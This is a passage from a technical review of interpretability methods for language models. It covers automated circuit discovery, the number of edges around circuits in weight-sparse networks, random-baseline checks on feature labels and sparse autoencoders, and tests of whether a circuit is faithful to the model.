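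Zheng and colleagues tested the method on indirect object identification and on predicting the last letter of a three-letter acronym, with 1,000 generated examples for each task. They removed the selected nodes and measured how much accuracy fell, and compared the result with activation patching, the strongest existing method in most of their tests:

| Model and task | Nodes, S3martCirc | Fall in accuracy | Nodes, activation patching | Fall in accuracy |
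|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, acronyms | 60 | 97.5% | 35 | 54.7% |
| GPT-2, names | 76 | 96.0% | 39 | 70.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, acronyms | 47 | 57.3% | No circuit found | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B, names | 35 | 69.0% | 13 | 59.2% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B, acronyms | 12 | 100% | 32 | 100% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B, names | 16 | 100% | 12 | 33.0% |

The circuits for GPT-2 are larger than those from activation patching, which accounts for some of the difference. The figures for activation patching on Qwen come from a single run. A fall in accuracy shows that the model needs the removed nodes, but not that it needs them specifically for this task, because removing nodes that it needs for all text would also lower accuracy.

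For acronyms in GPT-2, the method found four of the eight heads in a circuit that other researchers had worked out by hand. It correctly gave the label "passthrough" to a head that copies information from the previous token, and "functional" to one that promotes the answer's letter. It gave the other two heads it found different roles, although the earlier work had found that each can do both jobs.

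The search for nodes depends heavily on the task, although the measure of roles does not. In a test on GPT-2, results became much worse when Zheng and colleagues stopped using the right answers in training. They also note that a node's role depends on the task's activations, so the same node may get different labels on different tasks. Because the two roles don't describe subject matter, a researcher could use them to organise a circuit but would still need the concept labels from earlier steps.

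### Learning links by regression

CircuitLasso estimates the links themselves from activations. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, predict the activations of later nodes as weighted sums of the activations of earlier ones:

$$\min_A\; \lVert Z_{\text{later}} - A^\top Z_{\text{earlier}}\rVert_F^2 + \lambda \lVert A\rVert_1$$

Each column of $Z$ holds the activations for one input. Each entry of $A$ is a possible link, and the penalty $\lambda$ pushes weak links to zero. The order of the layers determines the direction of every link. The method is fast because it runs the model only once on each input and never changes anything inside the model.

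Yin and colleagues tested CircuitLasso on 17 small transformers with known circuits from the InterpBench collection. It made 3.16 errors per circuit on average, counting both missed and wrongly included edges, and took 16 seconds. Edge attribution patching made 3.61 errors and took 34 seconds, and a more accurate version made 2.98 errors and took 49 seconds.

These error counts look better than they are because the circuits are small. Most of the 16 synthetic circuits have only two or three edges, and the average is 3.3. A method that returned no edges would therefore average 3.3 errors, compared with about 2.3 for CircuitLasso. CircuitLasso found 40% of the true edges, while the more accurate version of attribution patching found 49%, and in four of the 16 cases CircuitLasso found none. It also returned slightly fewer false edges than the other methods.

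The researchers then used CircuitLasso to trace labelled features in GPT-2 small. They ran the model on 8,551 sentences that linguists had marked as acceptable or not, and recorded 32,768 autoencoder features at each of its 12 layers. They found the last-layer features that best predicted the linguists' judgements, labelled these features from examples, and followed the strongest links back through earlier layers. To check one feature's label, they replaced "himself" with "him" in "He said that himself was hungry", and the feature's activation at that word fell from 1.35 to zero. By tracing the links, they found related "-self" features in each of the last five layers. They also found a link from a feature for hunger or thirst to one for eating.

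Another link joined a hunger feature in layer 11 to the "-self" feature in layer 12. Yin and colleagues call this link spurious and attribute it to the two concepts often appearing in the same sentence. The method makes such errors likely because it averages each feature over the whole sentence before the regression, which removes any record of which word activated it. The two features then appear active together even though different words, "hungry" and "himself", activated them.

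Links can be spurious even without averaging. Suppose the word "hungry" activates one feature in an early layer and another in a later layer, but neither feature affects the other. Their activations rise and fall together, so regression can give a strong link between them, even though removing the earlier feature would leave the later one unchanged. Yin and colleagues accept that their links aren't exact causal effects. They tested their circuits by removing features from GPT-2 itself, and the results were similar to those of an intervention-based method. But they tested the links only by removing them from the regression model, which can't show whether GPT-2 uses them.

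The connection to the output is weak evidence too. GPT-2 predicts words, not linguists' judgements, so a feature can help to predict a judgement without affecting anything the model does. The predictions also generalised poorly, with accuracy falling from 95.7% on the training sentences to 72.8% on the test sentences. Test accuracy was still 69.1% when a strong penalty shrank the coefficients almost to zero.

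Even so, CircuitLasso comes closer to task-free work than the other two data-driven methods. The regression between layers doesn't use correct answers, so in principle it could run on general text. The task determines the choice of sentences and the judgements that set where the walk starts. Yin and colleagues chose the starting features and the branches they show because they were easy to interpret, so the examples don't indicate how many branches in a random sample would make sense.

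Comparing the regression links with the model's weights would remove some errors. In a weight-sparse network, a link can't be real if no path of nonzero weights joins the two nodes. In a dense network, such a path joins nearly every pair of nodes, so a researcher would have to change the earlier node and measure the effect on the later one. Regression could still save time by reducing the number of pairs to test, though any link it missed would not be tested.

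## Measuring how easily a circuit can be traced

A graph walk is harder when its nodes have more connections, because the researcher has to consider every edge at a node before knowing which ones belong to the circuit. Gao and colleagues therefore counted all the edges between a circuit's parts and the rest of the network, and compared this total with the number of edges in their explanation of the circuit. They expect circuits whose parts have fewer total edges to be easier to trace, and think those edges may also be easier to interpret.

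Suppose the bracket neuron from the opening example has seven nonzero weights besides the 2, −4 and 0.5 that explain it. Someone who reaches this neuron has ten edges to consider, and three of them, or 30%, belong to the circuit. Each neuron in the smallest GPT-2 reads from and writes to all 768 residual channels, so it has 1,536 edges, and the same three would be 0.2% of the total.

### Three circuits

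Gao and colleagues counted the edges in the three circuits they had worked out by hand. They chose these circuits because they looked simple, and each took one researcher about a day, including removing unnecessary nodes that the pruning algorithm had left in. The counts and verdicts below come from their paper, and the averages and percentage are this report's calculations from those counts.

| Circuit | Parts | Total edges | Edges per part | Edges used | Could someone trace it without task data? |
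|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing strings | 4 | 41 | About 10 | 9 (22%) | They are optimistic |
| Counting nested brackets | 6 | 283 | About 47 | Not reported | Progress would probably be difficult |
| Tracking a variable's type | 7 | 100 | About 14 | Not reported | It may be difficult |

The string-closing circuit, which carries the type of the opening quotation mark to the end of the string, has the fewest edges by either measure. Its four parts are two neurons, a value channel, and a query–key channel.

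The nested-bracket circuit averages an opening-bracket signal over the text so far. If the signal is $v$ at each opening bracket and zero elsewhere, then after $k$ opening brackets in $n$ tokens the depth channel holds

$$d = \frac{k\,v}{n}$$

and the model closes two brackets instead of one only when $d$ is above a threshold.

The formula shows why the model fails on long nested lists, since a longer list increases $n$. With $v = 1$, two brackets give 0.25 in a text of 8 tokens but 0.1 in a text of 20. If the threshold were 0.15, the model would close the longer nested list with one bracket. The formula also predicts that the model will mistakenly close a flat list with two brackets if an earlier comment contains an unmatched bracket, since that bracket increases $k$.

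Gao and colleagues confirmed this prediction too. They tested the full, unpruned model on lists of up to about 70 elements. In their plot, the depth channel falls from above 0.25 to about 0.1 as the list grows, and the model goes from the right ending to the wrong one. Dense models of similar ability also fail on long lists, so the failure is unlikely to be specific to sparse training, though the dense models may use a different circuit.

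Someone can therefore understand a circuit well enough to predict new failures even when its edge count is high. The edge count measures how hard the circuit is to find from the weights, whereas this circuit was found using task data.

The 283 edges also exclude the 59 largely redundant parts in layers 3 and 7, which add another 1,217. Gao and colleagues tested the last MLP block for redundancy and found a similar result to layer 3. Replacing its output with a linear substitute raised the loss on general code by 0.000058 nats per token, compared with 0.000269 for removing it. But a researcher working without task data would encounter these parts before knowing they were redundant. With them included, the circuit has 65 parts and 1,500 edges, or about 23 edges per part. Including them halves the average even though the circuit is harder to trace, so the average needs to be read together with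 the total.

The circuit for a variable's type has only slightly more edges per part than the string-closing circuit, but Gao and colleagues are less hopeful about it and present it as only partly interpretable, because its computation doesn't divide neatly into channels with one meaning each. The head that copies the variable's name uses one query–key channel and one value channel, while the head that later retrieves the type uses three query–key channels and two value channels. Someone tracing the circuit would have to consider three query–key channels together and follow information between tokens twice, and an edge count doesn't measure either difficulty.

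### Why edges per node matter more with depth

If every node offers $b$ edges to follow, a walk of $s$ steps has $b^s$ possible paths. The averages above give:

| Edges per node | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 14 | About 200 | About 38,000 |
| 47 | About 2,200 | About 4.9 million |

These numbers overstate the work somewhat. A researcher who moves only backwards through the network can ignore outgoing edges, which might halve the choices at each node. That would leave 25 two-step paths instead of 100 in the first circuit, and about 550 instead of 2,200 in the second. Paths also share nodes, so the number of labels to read grows more slowly than the number of paths. But the second circuit would still have about 22 times as many two-step paths as the first.

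Good labels help more as the walk gets longer. If they let the researcher reject 80% of the edges at each step, 10 choices become 2, and a four-step walk has 16 possible paths instead of 10,000. With 47 choices at each step, about 9 remain, which still leaves thousands of four-step paths.

The share of edges that belong to a circuit compounds in the same way. If 22% of the edges at each node belong to the circuit, someone who picks edges at random stays inside it for two steps about 5% of the time. For the dense bracket neuron, where the share is 0.2%, the chance is about 1 in 260,000.

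### Circuit size over 20 tasks

The main measure that Gao and colleagues use to compare models is different and requires task data. In each of their 20 hand-written tasks, the model has to choose between two ways of continuing some Python code, such as `]` or `]]`. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that keeps the task loss at or below 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. They then took the geometric mean of the numbers of edges:

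$$\bar E = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{20} E_t\right)^{1/20}$$

The geometric mean keeps one very large circuit from dominating the result. For three circuits with 10, 100 and 1,000 edges, it is 100, while the ordinary average is 370. Halving any one circuit also lowers the geometric mean by the same proportion, about 3.4% over 20 tasks, whether that removes 5 edges or 500.

The 16-fold gap between sparse and dense models with similar loss comes from this measure, and it was about as large when Gao and colleagues set other targets for the task loss. The string-closing circuit, which had 9 edges after a person cleaned it up, is far smaller than a typical one. Gao and colleagues plot the average circuit sizes for a range of sparse models on a scale from 512 to 4,096 edges.

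Such a gap could arise without any reduction in nodes. Suppose a dense circuit consists of 40 channels that an MLP block reads from, 40 neurons, and 40 channels that the block writes to. It has 40 × 40 edges on each side of the neurons, or 3,200 in total. A sparse circuit with the same number of nodes but only 1 in 16 of these weights would have 200 edges.

For the pruned vision transformers, Zhang calculated the share of each network's remaining weights that its circuits contained. The average was 22.8% in the dense model, and 24.2% and 24.9% in two pruned ones, so the circuits had shrunk no faster than the networks. The same calculation would be useful alongside the 16-fold result.

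The reason for the gap matters less to someone tracing a circuit, because fewer edges leave them fewer choices even if the computation uses as many nodes as before.

Counting only nodes can be misleading in the opposite direction. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* notes that an exact factorisation of a weight matrix may need only a few units for a task, even though each unit connects to almost every input and output. It therefore reports both selected units and active edges. Its main comparisons also require losses within 0.001 of each other, since a circuit could otherwise look smaller because it came from a worse model.

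Both counts depend on how thorough the search is and how it removes nodes. Gao and colleagues made 256 pruning runs for each combination of model and task, because the first settings usually gave poor results. Their learned pruning found much smaller circuits than ranking nodes by attribution did. A reported size is therefore that of the smallest circuit found, and a smaller one may exist. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a circuit for choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 nodes when Drori replaced the values of removed nodes with zero, but around 100 when he replaced them with their averages. Zhang's dense-model circuits shrank from 20.6% to 7.5% of the nodes as the penalty on circuit size rose fourfold, though the pruned models' circuits stayed larger at every setting. Comparisons made under the same settings are more reliable than the sizes themselves.

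The 20-task measure also leaves out a circuit's surroundings, which matter most to someone tracing it without a task. It counts only the edges between nodes that the search has already selected. In the string-closing circuit, it counts 9 edges and ignores the other 32 attached to those nodes. If the circuit's four parts were in the smallest GPT-2, they would have about 6,100 edges in total. The circuit might still be small, but it would be far harder to find by following edges.

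### What three cases can show

Three circuits are too few to set a threshold. The verdict changes from optimism at 10 edges per part to doubt at 14, but the circuits differ in other ways that could explain this. The verdicts are also only expectations, because Gao and colleagues didn't test whether anyone could trace the circuits without task data.

The counts also come from two networks. According to OpenAI's *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models*, the notes released with the code, the string-closing circuit is from an older model that has 118 million parameters, including zeros, and was trained somewhat differently from the published method. The other two circuits are from a model with 475 million parameters, and that model's page, OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*, also lists both circuits. The low count for closing strings could therefore be partly due to the network it came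 from.

The parts also differ in kind. For closing strings, Gao and colleagues count neurons and attention channels but not the residual channels between them. For nested brackets, they name seven channels, five of them residual, but don't specify which six they counted. A residual channel can connect to the token embeddings and to every layer, so it may well have more edges than a neuron. Part of the difference between 10 and 47 may therefore come from which kinds of node were counted. A fair comparison would count the same kinds in every circuit.

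A more basic limitation is that Gao and colleagues knew which parts to count because they had already found the circuits with task data. A researcher without a task can count the edges at any node in advance, and could use that total to choose a promising place to start. But the share of those edges that a circuit uses can be calculated only once the circuit is known, so it can help compare networks afterwards but can't guide a walk.

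A low share is also ambiguous. The unused edges may do nothing, or they may do something that the task doesn't test, as is likely for some of the unused edges in the string-closing circuit.

A node with few edges can still be hard to interpret. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found robust labels for 15% of weights in the sparse Python model. At that rate, about 6 of the 41 edges around the string-closing circuit would have a robust label, which is fewer than the number of edges the circuit uses. The rate was roughly a quarter for weights whose removal changes the loss by at least 0.0001. A small circuit isn't necessarily meaningful either, since Drori's pruning found one of about 30 nodes for a nonsensical task.

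Spreading the same connections over more nodes also lowers the number of edges per node. If four nodes with 10 edges each replace one node with 40, the average falls from 40 to 10 while the total stays at 40. This is an improvement if each new node has a clear meaning of its own, but the reader gains little if the four nodes only make sense together.

### Counting edges by their effect

A plain count of edges treats every nonzero weight as equally important, but Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found that some have effects no larger than noise. Some weak edges may exist only because training leaves at least four nonzero weights on each neuron and attention channel.

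One could instead weight each edge by its effect, the quantity already used to rank connections in dense models. This is a suggestion, not an established measure. Let $e_i$ be the average change in the model's predictions, measured as KL divergence, when someone removes edge $i$. The effective number of edges at a node is then

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i e_i\right)^2}{\sum_i e_i^2}$$

The result is 10 if ten edges have equal effects and 1 if a single edge has all the effect. For a node with two strong edges, with effects of 0.0010 and 0.0008, and eight weak ones with effects of 0.00001 each, the result is about 2.2. A reader who starts with the strongest edges therefore has roughly two choices to consider at this node instead of ten.

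The share of edges that the circuit uses can be weighted in the same way, by dividing the summed effects of the used edges by the summed effects of all the edges. If the circuit uses two of the ten edges, the plain share is 20% whichever two they are, but the weighted share is 96% for the strong pair and 1% for two weak ones. A weighted share of 1% would suggest that the explanation has missed most of what the node does on general text.

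Averaging the effects only over tokens where the node is active would be best. Otherwise an edge that matters only in nested lists would look negligible because nested lists are rare. Edges that duplicate each other, such as those through layers 2 and 3 in the nested-bracket circuit, still have to be removed together. The method needs an extra pass over the text for each edge, which is manageable for the 1,500 edges of that circuit but would be much harder for a whole network. The sparse models in Gao and colleagues' scaling experiments have between 0.9 and 14.8 million nonzero weights.

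Researchers could test whether either count predicts traceability by having people attempt blind walks, like the nine case studies on GPT-2 small, from nodes with few and many edges. If the effective number is the better measure, success should depend on it even among nodes with the same plain count.

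## Random baselines for interpretability

A circuit with few edges is easier to follow, but the reader still relies on the labels, and a label can score well for reasons unrelated to what the network learned. A language model can find something in common in almost any list of passages. Researchers check for this with random baselines, in which they replace one part of the procedure with something random, score the result the same way, and see how far the score falls.

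| Baseline | What is random | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random nodes | Which nodes the researcher shows | Did someone pick the readable ones? |
| Random tests | The positions at which a test for a weight is true | Could the test have passed by luck? |
| Shuffled labels | Which label goes with which node | Would any label do? |
| Random dictionary | Some or all of an autoencoder's features | Did learning the features improve the score? |
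| Untrained network | The weights of the network under study | Does the score reflect anything the network learned? |

A label can pass one of these comparisons and fail another. Suppose a feature in an untrained network fires only on the word "papers" and is labeled "the word papers". The label passes the shuffling test because another feature's label would score much worse, even though the network has learned nothing.

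### Random nodes

Gao and colleagues said they had cherry-picked the quotation-mark channel they showed on general data. They also published examples for four residual channels, which they chose at random after pruning the model on its general training data to remove dead nodes. For each channel, they showed code from the top and bottom 5% of its activations. They concluded that random nodes are "somewhat interpretable", especially since models like theirs are unlikely to represent very complex concepts.

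Removing dead nodes makes sense when testing whether working nodes have meanings, but the result then applies only to working nodes. If 30 of 60 working nodes are readable and another 40 are dead, half the working nodes are readable but only 30% of all nodes. The choice of examples does less to make nodes look readable, because the activations shown are almost exactly at the 5th and 95th percentiles rather than at the extremes, where nodes usually look cleanest. For two of the four channels, the value at one of these percentiles is zero, so those examples only show code on which the channel is inactive.

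Gao and colleagues gave no score for these nodes and showed no random nodes from a dense model for comparison, so "somewhat interpretable" is an impression from a few examples and may underrate or overrate the method. Their minimum of four nonzero weights per neuron may also keep useless neurons active, which could make random nodes look worse.

An untrained sparse network would be a useful control, because sparsity alone can make nodes easy to describe. If 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero, a random embedding matrix for 2,048 tokens and 2,048 channels has about 4,200 nonzero entries, or roughly two tokens per channel. One channel might respond only to "for" and a closing bracket. A label listing both tokens would be accurate, even though the pairing is random. All four published channels feed blocks in the second and third layers, where such simple responses are most likely to remain.

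### Random tests for a single weight

For individual weights, one can calculate what a random test would score. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim score a test by restoring a removed weight only where the test is true, then only where it is false. Let $\delta_i$ be the rise in loss at position $i$ when the weight is missing. If the effects at different positions simply add up, the test's recovery and inverse are

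$$r = \frac{\sum_{i:\,f(i)\text{ true}} \delta_i}{\sum_i \delta_i}, \qquad v = 1 - r$$

This is an approximation, because attention can carry a weight's effect from one position to another. Now suppose the test is true at a random share $p$ of positions, regardless of what the weight does. On average it captures a share $p$ of the total effect, so $r \approx p$ and $v \approx 1-p$. The score is

$$s = \min(r,\,1-v) \approx \min(p,\,p) = p$$

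A test may be true at no more than half of all positions, so a random test scores at most about 0.5, below the pass mark of 0.75.

That is only an average, and a single random test can do better by luck. Suppose a weight has equal effects at 20 positions and none elsewhere. A random test that is true at half of all positions passes if it includes at least 15 of the 20, which has a probability of about 2.1%. The procedure keeps the best of 100 tests, however, and the chance that at least one of 100 random tests passes is

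$$1 - (1 - 0.021)^{100} \approx 0.88$$

On new text, the winning test would have a 2.1% chance of passing again. If the weight's effect were spread evenly over 100 positions, even the best of 100 random tests would almost never pass. A random test is therefore more likely to pass by luck when the weight matters at only a few positions in the sample.

Held-out text is more important for the language model's tests than for random ones, because the model's input includes the passages in which the weight matters. A test can therefore be a list of words that happen to occur in those passages. Such a list fits them better than a random test would, but may fail on new passages.

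Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim cut their text into 12 separate slices. They used one slice to write the tests and choose the best, one for a single held-out check, and ten to see whether the result was stable. Each rate below is the share of nonzero weights that passed:

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten slices of new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python model, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Story model, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
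| Story model, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The Python model lost about one in twenty of its passing weights on new text, while Pythia-70m lost more than half. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim explain that more of the dense models' scores lie near 0.5, so they can pass by chance on one text and fail on the next. Without retesting on new text, Pythia-70m would appear to have about a third as many interpretable weights as the Python model, but with ten slices it has about a fortieth as many.

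A stricter baseline would score each weight with a test written for another weight. Many weights matter at common tokens such as commas, so a borrowed test about punctuation could score well above the share of positions it selects. Comparing a weight's own test with borrowed ones would show whether the test describes that weight in particular or only text where many weights matter.

### Shuffled labels and an early random dictionary

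Paulo and colleagues used two random baselines when they introduced intervention scoring, which measures how well a label fits the text a model writes when someone alters a feature. They tested features of a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B. One baseline used an autoencoder with random weights. The other kept the real features but assigned their labels at random. Real features with their own labels scored higher than both baselines, and their lead over the random features grew with stronger interventions. Paulo and colleagues took this as support for the scoring method.

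Shuffling labels among nodes shows how much of a score comes from what the nodes have in common. In an invented example, labels for a Python model score 0.80 on detection, where guessing would score 0.50. If many nodes respond to loops and many labels mention them, shuffled labels might score 0.62. Matching each label to its own node would then account for only 0.18 of the 0.30 gain over guessing. The shuffled score is a better baseline than guessing because it uses the same nodes, passages and style of label.

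Paulo and colleagues' random dictionary differs from the later ones because they trained no part of it and judged its features by their effect on the model's output. A random direction may have no describable effect on what the model writes, even if a language model can describe the passages that activate it.

### Untrained networks

In the best-known test of this kind, the network itself is random. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

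| Version | Weights | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Randomised, embeddings kept | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Trained |
| Fully randomised | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Random, fixed for each token |
| Initial | As they were before training began | As they were before training began |
| Noise control | Trained | New random vector every time a token occurs |

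Matching the mean and variance keeps the weights at the size they have after training, which can differ greatly from their initial size. On several measures, the randomised models were closer to the trained ones than the initial models were.

For each autoencoder, Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels for 100 random features, and the researchers tested the labels by fuzzing. The score is the probability that the scoring model ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

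In Pythia-6.9b, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. Detection scores showed a similar pattern. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. The results were similar when the autoencoders had ten times as much training text or different numbers of features. In Pythia-1b, very small autoencoders with four active features reconstructed activations much worse than the standard ones, but their labels scored about as well.

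The noise control has trained weights but no consistent vector for any token, and its features can't be labelled. The fully randomised model has no trained weights, but each token always starts from the same vector, and its features can be labelled well. These scores therefore seem to depend more on consistent token vectors than on learning.

Examples from the random models fit this explanation. In the fully randomised Pythia-6.9b, a feature in layer 20 fires on "Stark", whether in Starkville, Tony Stark or the name of a lighting company. In the initial version, a feature fires on "trainers", whether the word refers to tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. Some labels were poor. One feature fires on the letters "lat", as in "latimes" and "superlativeness", but its label begins "Common nouns, proper nouns, or adjectives found in various contexts". Comparing it with shuffled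 labels should show that this description is too broad.

Heap and colleagues suggest two ways in which such features could arise without training. One is that text already consists of many rare items, and random weights preserve this structure. Suppose an activation vector is $x = Dz$, where $z$ lists which few items are present and the columns of $D$ are their directions. After multiplication by a random matrix $W$,

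$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

The directions have changed, but the same few items are present, so an autoencoder may still find them. Random layers may also make activations sparser. When the researchers passed word vectors through a small random network, autoencoders could reconstruct the outputs with fewer active features than they needed for the inputs. The researchers leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

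A different measure did separate the models. For each feature, Heap and colleagues took its strongest examples and calculated the share $q_t$ of its total activation that falls on each token $t$. The entropy of these shares is

$$H = -\sum_t q_t \log_2 q_t$$

A feature that fires only on "Stark" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features become more abstract. In the random models, it was generally lower and didn't rise in the same way. Some features in the trained models combined high entropy with a high label score, whereas features in the random models that fired on a wider range of tokens usually had worse labels.

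Entropy can still undervalue a useful node. The bracket neuron from the opening example activates most strongly on one token, so its entropy on those examples is 0. Yet it computes something, because it doesn't fire on brackets in comments. A researcher would notice this only by looking at tokens where the neuron might have fired but didn't.

### Replies to the result

Heap and colleagues object to using a high average score as proof of learned features. They don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones, and they cite earlier work with different results. In one-layer transformers, label scores distinguished trained models from random ones, and in models of chess games, autoencoders found much more meaningful structure after training. Heap and colleagues point out that board games differ from language, where a single rare word often corresponds to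 a concept.

According to a commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers considered the results valid but thought the labelling software partly explained them. Heap and colleagues agree that other labelling models would be worth trying.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) repeats the comparison with GPT-2 and also reports high detection scores for an untrained network. It adds a check that doesn't depend on labels, looking for features that reappear across several autoencoders trained from different random starting points. None reappeared in the untrained network, so reappearance is useful evidence that a feature reflects something learned. However, many features of trained networks don't reappear either.

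For task-free work, the main risk is in early layers, where a feature that detects a single token may show only that tokens have different vectors. Researchers can still start a circuit from that feature, since circuits have to begin with tokens. But a good label for it is weak evidence that the labelling method can find learned computation in later layers.

### Random dictionaries on a trained network

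Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the trained network and make part of the autoencoder random. The group includes the three researchers behind the *Sparse Transformer* described earlier. As in a transcoder, a feature's encoder vector determines when it is active, and its decoder vector is the direction it adds to the output. The researchers compared fully trained autoencoders with three restricted kinds:

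- A frozen decoder has random directions that never change. Only the encoder learns.
- A soft-frozen decoder also starts with random directions, but each can move as long as its cosine similarity to its starting direction stays at 0.8 or more.
- A frozen encoder has random encoder vectors. Only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

Most of the tests used the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 features in 2,304 dimensions. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the autoencoder reproduces. Probing measures how well the best single feature predicts a concept such as sentiment, where guessing gives 0.5. Causal editing tests whether changing features can make the model place Paris in Japan, for example, while it still says that people there speak French. For one standard type of autoencoder, at the model's twelfth layer, the results were:

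| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

To test feature labels, Korznikov and colleagues sampled 200 features from each autoencoder. GPT-4o-mini wrote a label from up to 15 of a feature's strongest examples, then used the label to distinguish 50 passages that activated the feature from 50 random ones. The fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90, and the soft-frozen one scored 0.87 or 0.88 (the paper gives both figures). With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7.

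The researchers conclude that random baselines match trained autoencoders on standard tests. In their summary, the baselines score 0.87 against the trained autoencoders' 0.90 for labels, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But no single baseline in the table matches the trained autoencoder on all three tests. The probing score comes from the frozen decoder, which does badly at editing, and the editing score comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which does worse at probing.

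The remaining differences are also mostly real. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, with three training runs each, the trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. At the later Gemma layer, every autoencoder scored between 0.49 and 0.52 on editing, so the editing test could hardly have distinguished them there.

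How random the baselines are matters too. A cosine similarity of 0.8 leaves considerable room for learning. If $u$ is a feature's random starting direction and $w$ is a useful direction at right angles to it, the feature can move to

$$d = 0.8\,u + 0.6\,w$$

Its similarity to the useful direction is then 0.6. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about $1/\sqrt{2304} \approx 0.02$, so the soft-frozen feature can be about 29 times as well aligned with the useful direction as a random one typically is. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given true feature has almost no chance of lying within the permitted range of any starting direction, which makes close matches very unlikely but doesn't rule out partial ones like this.

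When they tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, the editing score fell only from 0.728 to 0.681, which they see as a sign that the test is insensitive to what the features learn. But the score fell to 0.562 when the directions couldn't move at all. Even a limit of 0.95 allows a direction to reach a similarity of 0.31 to a useful one, so a small amount of learning may account for much of the score.

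The frozen encoder is the more informative baseline for labels, because labels usually describe when a feature is active, and the encoder determines that. An autoencoder with a frozen or soft-frozen decoder still learns its encoder from a trained network, so its features can be active on meaningful sets of passages even though their output directions are mostly random. A frozen encoder can't learn when its features should be active, and far fewer of its features had good labels.

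Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether autoencoders recover features that are known in advance. They mixed 3,200 artificial features into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, nearly all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

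One possible defence is that features are meaningful in groups rather than individually. When the researchers allowed five features per concept, the best random baseline still came within 3 to 8% of the trained autoencoder. They add that people label and alter features one at a time, so this defence would undermine the main uses of autoencoders. They present the work as criticism of current tests rather than "a verdict against SAEs". They didn't test transcoders, which matter more for tracing circuits, though the same baselines would work there.

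### Comparing a circuit with random nodes

A researcher with a finished circuit can use random nodes to find out whether its nodes are unusually readable. Take an invented example. A circuit has 40 nodes, and 24 of them (60%) have labels that pass a test on new text. Of 40 working nodes drawn at random from the same network, 14 (35%) pass. The gap is 25 percentage points, and its standard error is

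$$\sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{40} + \frac{0.35 \times 0.65}{40}} \approx 0.108$$

or about 11 points. A 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 4 to 46 points. The circuit's nodes are probably more readable than average, but the data can't distinguish a slight advantage from a very large one.

Testing more random nodes helps only a little. With 400 of them and the same pass rate, the standard error falls to about 8 points, and it can't go below 7.7 because the circuit still has only 40 nodes. Duplicate nodes reduce the number of independent results. If the 40 nodes were 20 pairs, with both nodes in each pair carrying the same signal, the circuit would provide only 20 independent results. The standard error would rise to about 13 points, and the interval would include zero.

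The random nodes should also resemble the circuit's nodes in type, layer and how often they are active. The circuit might consist mainly of early, frequently active channels, which are easier to label. If 20 of 40 matched random nodes passed, the gap between the two groups' pass rates would shrink to 10 percentage points, with a standard error of 11. Whoever judges the labels shouldn't know which nodes belong to the circuit, and the same program should label both groups with the same number of attempts.

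Comparing a circuit's nodes with similar nodes outside it can show whether the circuit's nodes are easier to describe. It can't show whether the network uses those nodes together as proposed, because pruning can produce a small circuit even for a nonsensical task.

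## Testing whether a circuit is the model's own

A circuit can have readable nodes and still describe a computation that the model doesn't perform. To check for this, researchers change values inside the model, or give it new inputs, and see whether the model behaves as the circuit implies. Nearly all the evidence comes from circuits found with a task, but a circuit assembled without one would have to pass the same tests.

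### Four tests

A sufficiency test keeps the circuit and replaces the values of all other nodes. If the circuit does the computation by itself, the behaviour should survive. A necessity test removes only the circuit, and the behaviour should fail.

Korznikov and colleagues ran both tests on 16 circuits in their model with sparse activations, one for each of 16 story prompts. With 20 neurons per circuit, the circuits alone gave the expected next word an average of 1.01 times its original probability. Removing the circuit reduced the probability to a median of 12% of its original value, while removing 11 random neurons in one example left it at 99.8%. On some prompts, the circuit was sufficient but much of the probability remained after it was removed, so other neurons must support the same word.

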